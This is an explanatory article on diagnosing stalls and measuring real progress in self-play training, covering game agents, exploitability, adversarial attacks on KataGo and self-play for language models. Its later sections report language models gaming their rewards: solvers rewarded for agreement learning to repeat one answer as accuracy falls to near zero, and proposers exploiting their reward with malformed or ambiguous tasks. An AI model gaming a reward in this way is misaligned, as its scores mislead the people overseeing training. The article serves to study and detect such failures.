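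The final and most direct test of the cause is to train two copies of the checkpoint for the same number of games, one with the shaping reward and one without it. If only the copy without it starts fighting and then beats the other, the shaping reward was probably maintaining the passivity. Repeating the test with several random seeds guards against a lucky run. The comparison by Bansal and colleagues doesn't replace this test, because they trained their groups separately and did not try to get agents that had already become passive to fight again.

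The value network has learned to predict about 5 points for a full-length game, so its predictions will be far too high once the bonus is removed. Meisheri and colleagues faced a similar mismatch when they moved from imitation to reinforcement learning, so they froze the policy and trained only the value network for 10,000 games before continuing. Doing the same here would keep bad predictions from damaging the copy's policy.

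If the copy stays passive without the shaping reward, it may never try an attack that works. The team can start some games with the agents already in contact, or train another copy against weak opponents that are safe to attack. If that copy learns to attack and then beats the original, the original was stuck in a local optimum. If attacking still doesn't improve its results, avoiding fights may be the right strategy under the rules.

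### Passivity and sound defence

In games such as tic-tac-toe, strong players usually draw, so a high draw rate between late checkpoints is not a fault in itself. A sound defender should still punish mistakes and survive attacks, and a passive policy may fail at one or both.

Two Pommerman agents with similar names both draw many games. PPOAgent_Cautious, described above, never places a bomb, while CautiousAgent, a scripted player from *Skynet*, places one only when it is certain to kill an opponent. The learning agent in *Skynet* won about 70% of its games against the standard scripted player but only about 10% against CautiousAgent, and its other games ended in draws or in its own elimination. A team could tell the two cautious agents apart by saving positions in which a bomb is certain to kill and counting how often each agent places one.

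How much an agent moves also depends on its opponent. Meisheri and colleagues mapped where their more active agent went in 50 games against each type of opponent. It travelled widely to hunt opponents that could not leave their own corners, but often stayed closer to home against opponents that came to attack it. A team that watched only the games against attacking opponents might have called the agent passive.

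In a more recent example, *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) reports that a racing drone trained by self-play averaged 5.9 metres per second against an active opponent and 5.3 after the opponent had crashed. Its speed at the final gate fell from 8.3 to 5.4 metres per second. Slowing down was sensible because, with no rival left, the drone could collect its remaining rewards without taking risks. Passivity would have been a more likely explanation if the drone had also flown cautiously against an active opponent.

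These examples suggest three tests for a checkpoint that draws often. The first is to play it against opponents that make deliberate mistakes. The second is to start it in positions that a strong search program can win, and count how often the checkpoint wins them. The third is to train a new attacker against the frozen checkpoint, using only the outcome reward. If the attacker learns to win regularly, the checkpoint's defence is unsound. An attacker's failure is weaker evidence that the defence is sound, because a better attacker might still succeed.

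Running away can also be sound play if the rules let an agent escape until time runs out. In that case, removing the shaping reward won't make the agents fight, and the designer has to change the game. Under Resnick and colleagues' competition rules, a drawn Pommerman game is replayed, and if the replay is also a draw, the walls close in until one team wins.

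## Does beating every earlier checkpoint mean the agent is stronger?

An agent that beats all its earlier checkpoints has made historical progress, but it can still lose to opponents from outside its run, as Nolfi and Floreano found with robots trained against an archive of past champions.

### The archive paradox

The experiments compared two ways of choosing opponents. In the standard runs, each robot faced the champions of the previous ten generations. In the hall-of-fame runs, each robot faced ten champions picked at random from all previous generations.

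When the prey had only short-range sensors, the standard runs cycled and the hall-of-fame runs improved steadily. Nolfi and Floreano then took the best predator and the best prey from each of ten runs per method and played the two groups against each other. The hall-of-fame robots tended to do better, though by less than one would expect from the master tournaments within each run.

In the next experiment, the prey had a camera with a 240-degree view. The standard runs now improved too, and the hall-of-fame runs improved more when measured against their own history. But in matches between the groups, the standard predators did better than the hall-of-fame predators against both kinds of prey. Each group of prey did better than the other against predators from its own method.

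The results show that a larger gain against ancestors can come with a smaller gain in general strength, but they varied too much between runs to show that archives are harmful. Nolfi and Floreano's explanation for the smaller gain is that a growing archive weakens the pressure to deal with current opponents. By generation 100, only about one in ten of a hall-of-fame robot's opponents came from the last ten generations.

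Earlier checkpoints from the same run are also a narrow test. Each checkpoint inherits most of its behaviour from the one before and practises only against attacks that its training opponents use. If no checkpoint ever discovers a flank attack, none will learn to defend against it. An outside agent that uses the attack could then beat all of them, even though their matches against one another show steady progress. Adding more checkpoints from the same run would not reveal this weakness, and neither would Nash averaging, which only reweights the policies already in the pool.

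Miconi and Channon tested their simulated creatures against opponents from another run. They took 50 champions from each of four populations, two from each of two runs, and counted how many of the 150 champions in the other three populations each one beat. In one population, six champions had beaten every opponent from their own run. Two of them beat nearly all 150 champions, but the other four beat far fewer.

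Unbeaten records were just as misleading for comparing runs, since a perfect record can simply mean that the run produced weak opponents. One population had three champions that were unbeaten within their run, and a population from the other run had none, yet the second population did much better overall.

### Progress over 150,000 generations

Simione and Nolfi designed an algorithm to discard changes that help only against current opponents. In each phase, ten agents evolve against ten of the 80 opponents for 100 generations. The other 70 serve as a validation set, which the evolving agents don't meet during that phase. The program then ranks the old and new agents by their results against all 80 opponents and keeps the best 80 agents.

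They compared this "generalist" algorithm with two others. A simplified version kept the validation step but did not specially choose varied opponents or reward wins against strong ones. The plain algorithm tested every agent against every current opponent and had no separate validation set. Each algorithm had five runs of 150,000 generations.

The table gives the last generation at which Simione and Nolfi detected progress.

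| Algorithm | Historical progress, predators | Historical progress, prey | Global progress, predators | Global progress, prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 130,000 | 140,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Simplified | 140,000 | 140,000 | 90,000 | 110,000 |
| Plain | None | None | None | None |

The dates for global progress come from matches against opponents from generation 150,000. Slow progress may have continued after those dates, because five runs may be too few to detect it. The plain algorithm produced one significant gain for prey, at generation 80,000, but it did not last, and one such result is unsurprising among so many comparisons.

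These late opponents still came from the same runs as the agents, so Simione and Nolfi also played the final generalist robots against robots from the other two algorithms. Generalist predators scored higher against prey from either of the other algorithms than against generalist prey. Generalist prey likewise scored higher against the other algorithms' predators. These results suggest that the generalist algorithm had produced both better predators and better prey. They are stronger evidence than the dates in the table because the opponents came from separate runs.

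### Four algorithms and forty champions

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* extended this work to four algorithms, with ten runs each. Each run lasted 75 billion simulation steps. The researchers chose one champion predator and one champion prey from the last 40 generations of each run, then played all 40 predators against all 40 prey. Each champion therefore faced one opponent from its own run and 39 from other runs, which it had not trained against.

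Predators scored between 0 and 1, with higher scores for faster captures. The prey's score was 1 minus the predator's.

| Algorithm | Source of training opponents | Predators' average | Prey's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | All past champions | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | Up to 25,000 past champions, with consistently inferior ones removed | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | Past champions from ten separate populations | 0.415 | 0.613 |
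| Generalist | Ten of the 80 current opponents, with the full 80 used to check the results | 0.572 | 0.720 |

The gap between Archive and Archive* suggests that the variety of old opponents matters. Both keep every past champion, but Archive* collects them from ten populations that evolve separately. Together, the ten populations used as many simulation steps as Archive's single population, so each had only about a tenth as much training, yet their champions did significantly better.

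The paper also concludes that Archive* outperformed Maxsolve*, but its direct cross-tests don't firmly support this, since neither the predator nor the prey result reached the paper's threshold for significance. The generalist algorithm's advantage over the other three algorithms did reach that threshold.

With all four methods, later robots usually did better than earlier ones against opponents from future generations, so all four made progress overall. But three of them also had periods in which the robots got worse. Only the generalist method improved in every phase, though this is an average over ten runs, which could hide setbacks in individual ones. These results explain two statements in the paper's abstract that appear to contradict each other, that all four methods led to global progress in the long term and that only the generalist method was capable of producing global progress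 during evolution.

### Opponents from outside the run

A team can test a lineage with four kinds of outside opponents. The table lists them from the weakest test to the strongest.

| Opponent | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted player | The loss of a basic skill | Any weakness that its few fixed tactics don't reach |
| Agent from an independent seed | Habits that work only within one run | A blind spot common to the training method |
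| Held-out population | Weaknesses against a wide range of styles | An attack that no member of the population uses |
| Newly trained best response | Weaknesses specific to the policy under test | Attacks that the learning algorithm fails to find |

Scripted players are easy to run and stay the same from one project to the next. In Territory Paint Wars, even games against an opponent that moved at random revealed a collapse that did not show in the self-play win rate. But a good agent soon beats scripted players every time, and further improvement then has no effect on the score.

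Training the same method several times with different random seeds produces opponents of roughly the right strength. The team freezes checkpoints at matching stages and plays each run's checkpoints against those of the other runs. If checkpoint 20 beats checkpoint 10 from its own run but does no better than checkpoint 10 against the other runs, the apparent improvement is probably limited to opponents from its own run.

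A held-out population should also include agents with different algorithms, rewards or network designs, and human players if possible. The team must keep this population out of both training and checkpoint selection. The generalist algorithm's validation opponents don't qualify, because the algorithm uses results against them to decide which agents survive. They help it find general strategies, but the final assessment needs other opponents.

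All these opponents existed before the test began, so none of them was trained to exploit the checkpoint's weaknesses. A new attacker can be trained to do this, and its results are easiest to interpret with a measure of how badly a policy can lose.

### Exploitability and NashConv

Exploitability compares a policy's result against its best response with the result of equilibrium play. Let *v*ᵢ* be player *i*'s expected result at equilibrium, and let *b*(πᵢ) be the best response to policy πᵢ. The player's shortfall is

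δᵢ = *v*ᵢ* − *v*ᵢ(πᵢ, *b*(πᵢ)).

In a two-player zero-sum game, NashConv is the sum of the two players' shortfalls, δ₁ + δ₂, and exploitability is their average, (δ₁ + δ₂)/2. Both are zero at a Nash equilibrium. Before comparing published values, a reader should check whether they are sums or averages.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. An opponent that knows this can calculate the value of each reply.

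| Opponent's move | Wins | Losses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 20% | 30% | −0.1 |
| Paper | 50% | 20% | 0.3 |
| Scissors | 30% | 50% | −0.2 |

The best response is to play paper every time, which earns 0.3 per game. An equilibrium policy would concede 0, so this policy falls short by 0.3. If both players use this policy, NashConv is 0.6 and exploitability is 0.3.

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays the same move has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. If a run cycles from always playing rock to always playing paper to always playing scissors, its exploitability stays at 1, even though each checkpoint beats the one before it in every game. Progress towards equilibrium would bring exploitability down towards 0.

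The same definition works when one seat has an advantage. In phantom tic-tac-toe, where players can't see each other's marks, the first player averages about 0.667 at equilibrium. Suppose a policy averages 0.5 against its best response when it moves first, and its opponent averages 0.9 when the policy moves second. The policy falls short of equilibrium by 0.167 and 0.233, so its exploitability is the average of the two, 0.2.

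### Exact values in larger games

An exact calculation has to consider every situation a player could face, so for years researchers mostly used it on toy games. Leduc poker, a common choice, has only 936 information states, which are situations as they appear to a player who can't see everything. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released exact calculations for a version of liar's dice and four board games with hidden moves, which each have between 6 million and 27 million information states.

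Their program stores each game in a form about 1,000 times more compact than the full tree of possible games. Evaluating a board-game policy takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds, so a team could measure 20 checkpoints in half an hour at most. For these games, a curve of those measurements directly tracks progress towards equilibrium, and the team doesn't need to choose opponents.

Rudolph and colleagues used it to compare seven learning algorithms in 7,000 training runs. Three were general-purpose policy-gradient methods, including PPO, trained in ordinary self-play. Three others used more elaborate schemes from game theory, such as fictitious play and double oracle, which are guaranteed to reach equilibrium in their original, exact forms. None of these three outperformed the general-purpose methods.

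This result limits what one can conclude from the failure of Simione and Nolfi's plain algorithm, because simple self-play can reach low exploitability if its settings suit the game. The entropy coefficient, which controls how strongly training rewards a policy for keeping its choices random, mattered especially. The best average results came from values between 0.05 and 0.2, but seven popular software libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01. If a run stalls in a game with hidden information, it may therefore be better to increase the policy's randomness before trying a new opponent pool.

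Rudolph and colleagues stress that four of their five games are similar, that they tested only one version of each elaborate scheme, and that they stopped every run at 10 million steps. Preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving with more training.

They also object to judging algorithms by direct matches, because strength in games with hidden information is often cyclic. In their own experiments, however, direct matches between the algorithms led to much the same conclusions as measuring exploitability.

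### Why a learned best response gives a lower bound

Nobody can calculate exact exploitability for full-size Go or no-limit poker. A team can instead freeze the policy and train a new agent to beat it. The frozen policy is then a fixed part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a best response.

The true best response scores at least as much against the policy as any other opponent, including the trained attacker. The attacker's expected score minus what equilibrium play would concede is therefore a lower bound on the policy's shortfall. A successful attack proves that the policy has a weakness, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the attacker learned badly.

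*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measures how far such attackers fall short. Its attacker combines a neural network with a search that can consult the frozen policy. The paper tests this attacker on three very simple policies in a reduced form of two-player no-limit poker, where the exact answer is known, and compares it with local best response, an older method that uses a shallow search and a hand-written poker rule. The values below are NashConv, in big blinds (a standard bet) per game.

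| Frozen policy | Trained attacker | Local best response | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| Chooses at random | 8.71 | 5.69 | 8.80 |

The trained attacker found only 69% of the weakness in the policy that always calls, and the older method found only 65% of the weakness in random play. The higher of the two values is more than 98% of the exact value in every row. This is a good reason to use several kinds of attacker and report the most successful one, after replaying its match to remove the bias from picking the highest score.

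Timbers and colleagues also show that a single match can badly understate a weakness. They trained an agent for Leduc poker with A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. A near-equilibrium player beat it by only 0.72 points per game, but a best response would have won about 2.39. This made the trained agent slightly more exploitable than one that played at random.

Nolfi and Floreano tried a similar test in 1998, evolving new robots from scratch against one frozen champion. In most of their set-ups, the new robots quickly reached nearly perfect results. But in an arena with 13 obstacles, where robots located each other by light, eight of ten attempts produced predators that caught the frozen prey less than 15% of the time. In nine of the ten co-evolution runs, the best predators caught the best co-evolved prey at least 25% of the time, so better predators did exist.

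The new predators failed because beginners almost never caught the prey, so selection had no score differences to act on. An attacker trained against a self-play checkpoint can fail for the same reason. Starting some attackers from existing checkpoints, or training them against weaker versions of the target first, makes it less likely that a lack of early wins will be mistaken for a sound defence.

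Lower bounds on exploitability can also mislead a team that compares generations. If attackers earn 0.6 against an early checkpoint and 0.2 against a late one, the late checkpoint may be less exploitable, or its attackers may have learned less. Giving every attacker the same training budget and repeating the test with several seeds makes the comparison fairer, but the results are still only lower bounds.

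### AlphaStar's exploiters

DeepMind built attackers into the training of AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program from 2019. The training league contained three kinds of agents.

- Main agents, which were meant to become strong all-round players, trained against themselves and against past versions of every agent in the league.
- Main exploiters trained against the main agents to find their current weaknesses.
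- League exploiters looked for strategies that worked against the league as a whole.

An exploiter did not have to be a good player in general. When it beat its targets often enough, or ran out of time, the program added a frozen copy of it to the league. Main exploiters then started again from a network that had learned to imitate human games, so the next attempt might find a different weakness. The main agents had to learn to beat these frozen copies without forgetting how to beat their other opponents.

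This method addresses weaknesses that a single lineage would miss, because exploiters can introduce attacks that the main agents would never use against one another. But once an exploiter joins the league it becomes a training opponent, so beating it is only historical progress. The evidence of wider strength came from games on the public ladder, where AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. These players were a very large and varied held-out population, although most were not training specifically to beat AlphaStar.

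### Trained adversaries in Go

Go provides the clearest case of a strong lineage with a serious weakness. KataGo had become far stronger than any human through self-play. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others trained adversaries against a frozen copy of it, and in 2023 they reported a win rate above 97% against KataGo at superhuman settings. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and there are no draws, the adversary's expected score is at least 0.94, which gives a very high lower bound on KataGo's exploitability.

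The adversaries won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo, not by playing better Go. Their most effective attack led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounded. KataGo did not recognise the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Human experts learned the attack and used it to beat strong programs without a computer's help.

The attack also worked against some other strong Go programs, though the adversary won far less often against programs it had not practised against. Independent runs can therefore share a weakness, perhaps because their networks and training methods are similar. Playing several such programs against each other would probably not have revealed the problem, since nothing in their training encouraged them to use the attack.

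KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, but new adversaries still found ways to win. In 2024 Tom Tseng and others tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, alternating between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them, and using a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring.

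The second defence repeats the archive paradox on a smaller scale. A defender that beats every previous attacker has made historical progress, but the next attacker may still beat it. After any repair, the useful test is a new attack on the repaired policy, with at least as large a budget as the earlier successful attack had.

### Can an exploitable agent still be improving?

KataGo still beat almost every opponent that wasn't using the trick, so exploitability is arguably the wrong standard. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player who loses to one clever line and a player who always resigns are both maximally exploitable, though the first is obviously better. They consider exact exploitability neither feasible nor useful in large games where both players see the full game state.

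Nolfi and Floreano report that in several of their set-ups, a simple specialist could always beat even the best all-round robot. If no strategy works against everyone, an agent that keeps adapting to its current opponents may be doing as well as it can. They suggest that cycling through strategies in such a game could be a good solution rather than a failure.

The right standard depends on the opponents. Suppose a population plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. The equilibrium policy averages 0 per game against this population, while always playing paper averages 0.4. Switching from equilibrium to paper raises exploitability from 0 to 1. The switch is an improvement if those opponents never change, but the agent will lose every game if they respond by always playing scissors.

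In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, two generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey from the other algorithms, which is good evidence of broad skill. Another generalist predator was generally effective, but one prey moved back and forth in a way that made the predator spin harmlessly on the spot. An average over many opponents would barely reflect that flaw, but an opponent free to choose its tactics could exploit it every time.

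A team that expects ordinary opponents should therefore give most weight to results against a held-out population that resembles them. Results against a newly trained attacker matter more if opponents can study the agent, copy successful tricks or choose when to play. The two tests can lead to different conclusions about whether a run has stalled, because average results may level off while the agent fixes its worst weaknesses, or keep rising while an old weakness remains.

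Even when trained attackers eventually beat every checkpoint, the amount of training they need can still show improvement. Timbers and colleagues propose judging an agent partly by this amount. If attackers reach a 50% win rate against an early checkpoint after one million games and against a late one after 50 million, the late checkpoint's weaknesses are harder to find. The attackers need the same starting points and learning settings against both checkpoints. A few should start with some ability to win, so that a lack of early reward isn't mistaken for extra strength in the checkpoint.

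## How do the checks apply to language models trained by self-play?

Before comparing checkpoints of a language model, developers have to decide what counts as a match. They use self-play in three main ways, and a match means something different in each.

| Set-up | Examples | A match between generations |
|---|---|---|
| Models play games against each other. | SPIRAL | Two frozen checkpoints play the game from both seats. |
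| A proposer writes tasks for a solver. | Absolute Zero, R-Zero | A solver from one generation answers tasks from another generation's proposer. |
| A judge compares the model with its previous version. | Self-rewarding training | Two generations answer the same prompts, and the judge picks the better answer. |

SPIRAL, a method from 2025, trains a language model on zero-sum games, so the checkpoint tournament carries over almost unchanged. It helps to count losses from illegal moves separately, because a model can lose by formatting its move badly. The games are meant to improve the model's reasoning. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists a 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 42.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks before SPIRAL training and 47.0% after it. A game tournament can't measure such gains, so the team also needs fixed tests outside the game.

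In Absolute Zero, one model both proposes and solves coding tasks, and the correct answers come from running the code. R-Zero trains a separate proposer and solver in alternating rounds and has no outside source of answers. Its solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer becomes the training label. Self-rewarding models score their own answers.

### Why the success rate can be flat by design

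R-Zero's proposer earns the most when the solver is maximally uncertain. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, write this reward as

*r* = 1 − 2|*p* − 1/2|,

where *p* is the share of the solver's answers that match the label. The reward is 1 at *p* = 50%, 0.5 at 25% or 75%, and 0 at 0% or 100%. R-Zero also subtracts a penalty for similar questions in the same batch.

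Suppose a solver of skill *s* answers a task of difficulty *d* correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(*s* − *d*))). The proposer's reward is then highest at *d* = *s*. If the solver's skill rises from 0 to 2 and the proposer raises the difficulty to match, the success rate is 50% before and after. It would have risen to 88% on the original tasks, but the proposer no longer writes them. The curve is flat because the tasks got harder, whereas in symmetric games it is flat because two copies of a policy must split their results.

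Many systems flatten the curve further by filtering the tasks. R-Diverse, for example, keeps only questions on which between 30% and 80% of the solver's answers agree. Other rewards push the curve down. The proposer in Kuba, Gu and colleagues' *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) gets a higher reward when the solver scores badly, so the solver's average score can fall while both roles improve.

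When the label comes from a majority vote, *p* measures agreement, which may differ a lot from accuracy. If four of eight answers are 12 and only one is the correct answer, 15, agreement is 50% and accuracy is 12.5%. A question with two equally natural readings can keep agreement near 50% however skilled the solver is, so the proposer can earn the maximum reward with questions from which the solver learns nothing.

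Targeting 50% isn't necessarily good for learning either. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested this reward for Absolute Zero's proposer, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%.

### A grid of solvers and proposers

A grid of results can separate the solver's progress from changes in the tasks.

1. Freeze the solver and the proposer at several generations.
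2. Draw the same number of tasks from each proposer, without filtering them by the solver's success.
3. Obtain correct answers from a source outside the run, such as a program, a proof checker or a human expert.
4. Set malformed tasks aside and record their share for each proposer.
5. Give every solver every remaining task, with the same prompt and sampling settings.

Suppose a run has three solvers, S1 to S3, and three proposers, P1 to P3. In the first example, the solvers get better and the tasks get harder. Each cell is the percentage of correct answers.

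| Better solvers | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1's tasks | 50 | 62 | 73 |
| P2's tasks | 38 | 50 | 62 |
| P3's tasks | 27 | 38 | 50 |

In the second example, the solver has stopped improving and the tasks get easier.

| Easier tasks | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1's tasks | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| P2's tasks | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| P3's tasks | 73 | 73 | 73 |

The training log records only the diagonal, where each solver attempts tasks from the proposer of its own generation. The solve rate there stays at 50% in the run that is improving and rises from 50% to 73% in the run that has stalled. Comparing solvers along a row correctly shows whether each run is improving, because every solver in a row attempts the same tasks.

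Malformed tasks can raise or lower a cell's score. Suppose 40 of P3's 100 questions have no correct answer, and S3 gets half of the other 60 right. Its accuracy on valid questions is 50%. Counting the malformed questions as failures lowers the score to 30%. If the score measures agreement instead, and S3 always gives the same stock reply to malformed questions, those 40 count as successes and the score can reach 70%.

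Li and colleagues published a grid of this kind for R-Diverse, their modified version of R-Zero. They took 200 questions from the proposer in each of five rounds and used GPT-4o to label the answers.

| Questions from | Base model | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 | Solver 4 | Solver 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 47.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 60.5 |
| Round 2 | 44.0 | 50.5 | 54.0 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
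| Round 3 | 46.5 | 47.5 | 49.5 | 51.5 | 53.0 | 56.5 |
| Round 4 | 40.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 51.5 | 51.0 |
| Round 5 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 39.5 | 43.0 | 47.0 | 50.5 |

Each proposer trained against the solver from the round before. In those pairings, the solver scores 47.5%, 50.5%, 49.5%, 48.0% and 47.0%, which would look like a stall in a training log. Yet the last solver beats the base model on all five sets by 10 to 13 points, which is well beyond chance over 1,000 questions. The differences between solvers from consecutive rounds are often too small to trust with 200 questions per set.

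The evidence that the questions got harder is a little weaker, because two random sets of 200 questions can by chance differ by nearly ten points. GPT-4o can also supply a label for a question that has no correct answer, so some of the apparent difficulty could come from malformed questions or wrong labels.

Chae and colleagues in effect ran two columns of such a grid. They gave 800 questions from different stages of an Absolute Zero run to the trained 7-billion-parameter model and to its base model, with eight attempts per question. Solve rates fell on later questions, so the proposer had moved to harder tasks. They didn't test solvers from the middle of the run, so the results can't show when the solver improved.

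Full grids are still a reasonable extension for most proposer-solver systems. They take more work than the two examples suggest when checking answers takes a lot of work, but a team can start with the first, middle and last generations.

### Invalid tasks and false agreement

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of tasks matters compared with the choice of reward. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs and predict their output. In some runs, a data gate admitted a program to the training set only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. In others, the gate was off, and every response in a readable format was admitted.

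The solver's reward came either from running the program or from agreement among its own 16 answers. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, and the reference answer was either the program's real output or the output the proposer claimed. The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language with 15 operators, where every valid program returns a single integer.

| Gate | Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, tiny language |
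|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | Real output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the tiny language. The Python solver learned with the gate on, even when its reward never used a correct answer, but collapsed under every reward with the gate off.

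The collapse had two causes. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, whether it was right or not. Within about 200 steps, their reward was close to its maximum and their accuracy was close to zero. Solvers rewarded for correct output failed because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output changed from run to run or depended on side effects. In the tiny language, which rules out such programs, these solvers stayed near their starting accuracy.

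The Python result is too large to dismiss, although each configuration appears to have been run only once. The gains in the tiny language are less certain. The test in that language had 150 problems, and Pu and colleagues treat a score of 60% with the gate as learning but 58% without it as no change from the baseline, a difference of two points.

They also varied the gate's strictness in runs that used agreement as the solver's reward. When the gate let through 5% of the programs that failed its check, the gap between agreement and true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out Python tasks hardly moved, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Held-out accuracy was still 65.1% when the gate let through 20% of failing programs, but only 0.4% when it let through 40%. A broader average over several kinds of test did not show this collapse, since at 40% it was 32.9%, slightly above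 its starting value of 31.3%.

A team that trains on agreement should therefore check a sample of the labels every round and plot their accuracy beside the reward. Label accuracy doesn't always fall. *EasyRL*, the method in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), chooses which samples it labels, and its labels became more accurate over three rounds. But when Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) continued training under the same settings in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, further rounds brought little gain or a loss. They suspect that label errors had accumulated.

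A strict gate may also limit learning by admitting too few new tasks. In the Python runs, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs eventually entered the training set. The best run learned quickly until about step 160, more slowly from stored tasks until step 440, and then stagnated. Loosening the gate didn't help. A run that switched to a 5% leak after 150 strict steps reached 48.1% at step 500, compared with 68.6% for the run that stayed strict. Logging how many new tasks pass the gate would show whether a plateau begins when that number falls close to zero.

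### Tasks that come back

A proposer can also repeat itself across rounds, much as a cycling agent returns to an old strategy. Li and colleagues found this in R-Zero. The 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score peaked at 49.1% in round 3 and fell to 42.9% by round 5, almost back to the base model's 42.6%. An 8-billion-parameter model declined less and finished at 53.1%, above its starting point of 49.2%.

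R-Zero's repetition penalty improved throughout, but it compares only the wording of questions in the current batch. It treats a puzzle about chickens and rabbits as different from one about cars and wheels, even if both lead to the same equations. Li and colleagues translated each question into a short program with neutral variable names and compared the programs. GPT-4o then checked each new question against the three closest earlier questions. The share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% in R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% in R-Diverse, which penalises similarity to all earlier questions.

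Some of the rise in R-Zero may come from the store of old questions growing every round, which makes a close match for a new question more likely even if the proposer hasn't changed. Comparing each round with a fixed number of earlier questions would be fairer. The fall in R-Diverse is more convincing because it happened despite the growing store.

Removing the memory-based method, which also replays old questions to the solver, lowered R-Diverse's final mathematics average from 52.6% to 49.6%. This supports the idea that repetition contributes to the decline, although other parts of the method mattered too.

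### Learnable information gain

Wang and colleagues propose a single number for how much new material each round contains.

1. Train a small language model on the questions and answers from round *t* − 1.
2. Measure how hard each token is for that model to predict, as its average negative log-probability, in round *t* and in round *t* − 1.
3. Subtract the older round's average from the newer one's.

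If the averages are 1.35 for the new round and 1.20 for the old one, the gain is 0.15. A gain near zero suggests that the new round resembles the old one. The researchers raise an alarm when the gain falls below a tenth of its value in the first round, and stop training if it stays that low for two rounds.

In a 15-round run of a loop based on R-Zero, information gain reached zero in round 3 and accuracy peaked in round 4. Reward variance, policy entropy and two measures of how varied the wording was fluctuated without giving a clear warning. Across six self-training methods, information gain reached zero one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping at that point raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within one percentage point of the average for the best checkpoints.

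The measure compares each round only with the previous one, so it can miss repetition over longer periods. If a proposer alternates between geometry and algebra, every round differs from the one before, and the gain can stay positive long after the solver has mastered both. Comparing new tasks with the whole history would reveal the repetition. Nonsensical tasks are also hard to predict, so a high gain is a good sign only if the tasks are valid.

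*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) likewise attributes stagnation to a shortage of learnable information rather than to weak reward optimisation. In *RemoteZero* (2026), which trains models to interpret geographic images, test accuracy rose from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds and was levelling off. Accuracy kept improving when the researchers repeatedly doubled the training data, so the plateau was mainly due to the limited amount of data.

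### When the solver's answers narrow

A language model can become more accurate on its first attempt while losing some of its alternative solutions. Researchers detect this with pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.

Chae and colleagues compared Absolute Zero models with their base models on coding and mathematics. The trained models did better at small *k* but worse at large *k*, although the difference at large *k* was not statistically significant. Self-play may therefore have raised the probability of solutions that the base model could already find, without adding many new ones.

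Entropy fell in all runs. It stayed higher in the 3-billion-parameter model when the researchers froze the proposer, and it was always higher for the proposer than for the solver. Tracking entropy separately for each role is worthwhile because an average over both can hide a solver that has become almost deterministic.

Falling entropy is a sign of narrowing, and pass@*k* helps show whether the narrowing is harmful. Wang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 500 held-out problems at several points in their 15-round run.

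| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4, the accuracy peak | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

By round 15, the model had lost both accuracy and variety. If pass@1 had risen while pass@8 fell, the model would have become more reliable on familiar problems but forgotten how to solve some others. That forgetting would not show up in first-attempt accuracy alone.

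### A proposer that exploits its reward

Wang and colleagues cite *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which attributes plateaus in long runs to the proposer's reward. Bailey, Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs. For each unsolved statement, a proposer wrote a simpler related one. The proposer earned more reward for statements that the solver could prove only occasionally, and this reward was multiplied by a quality score from a third model, called the Guide.

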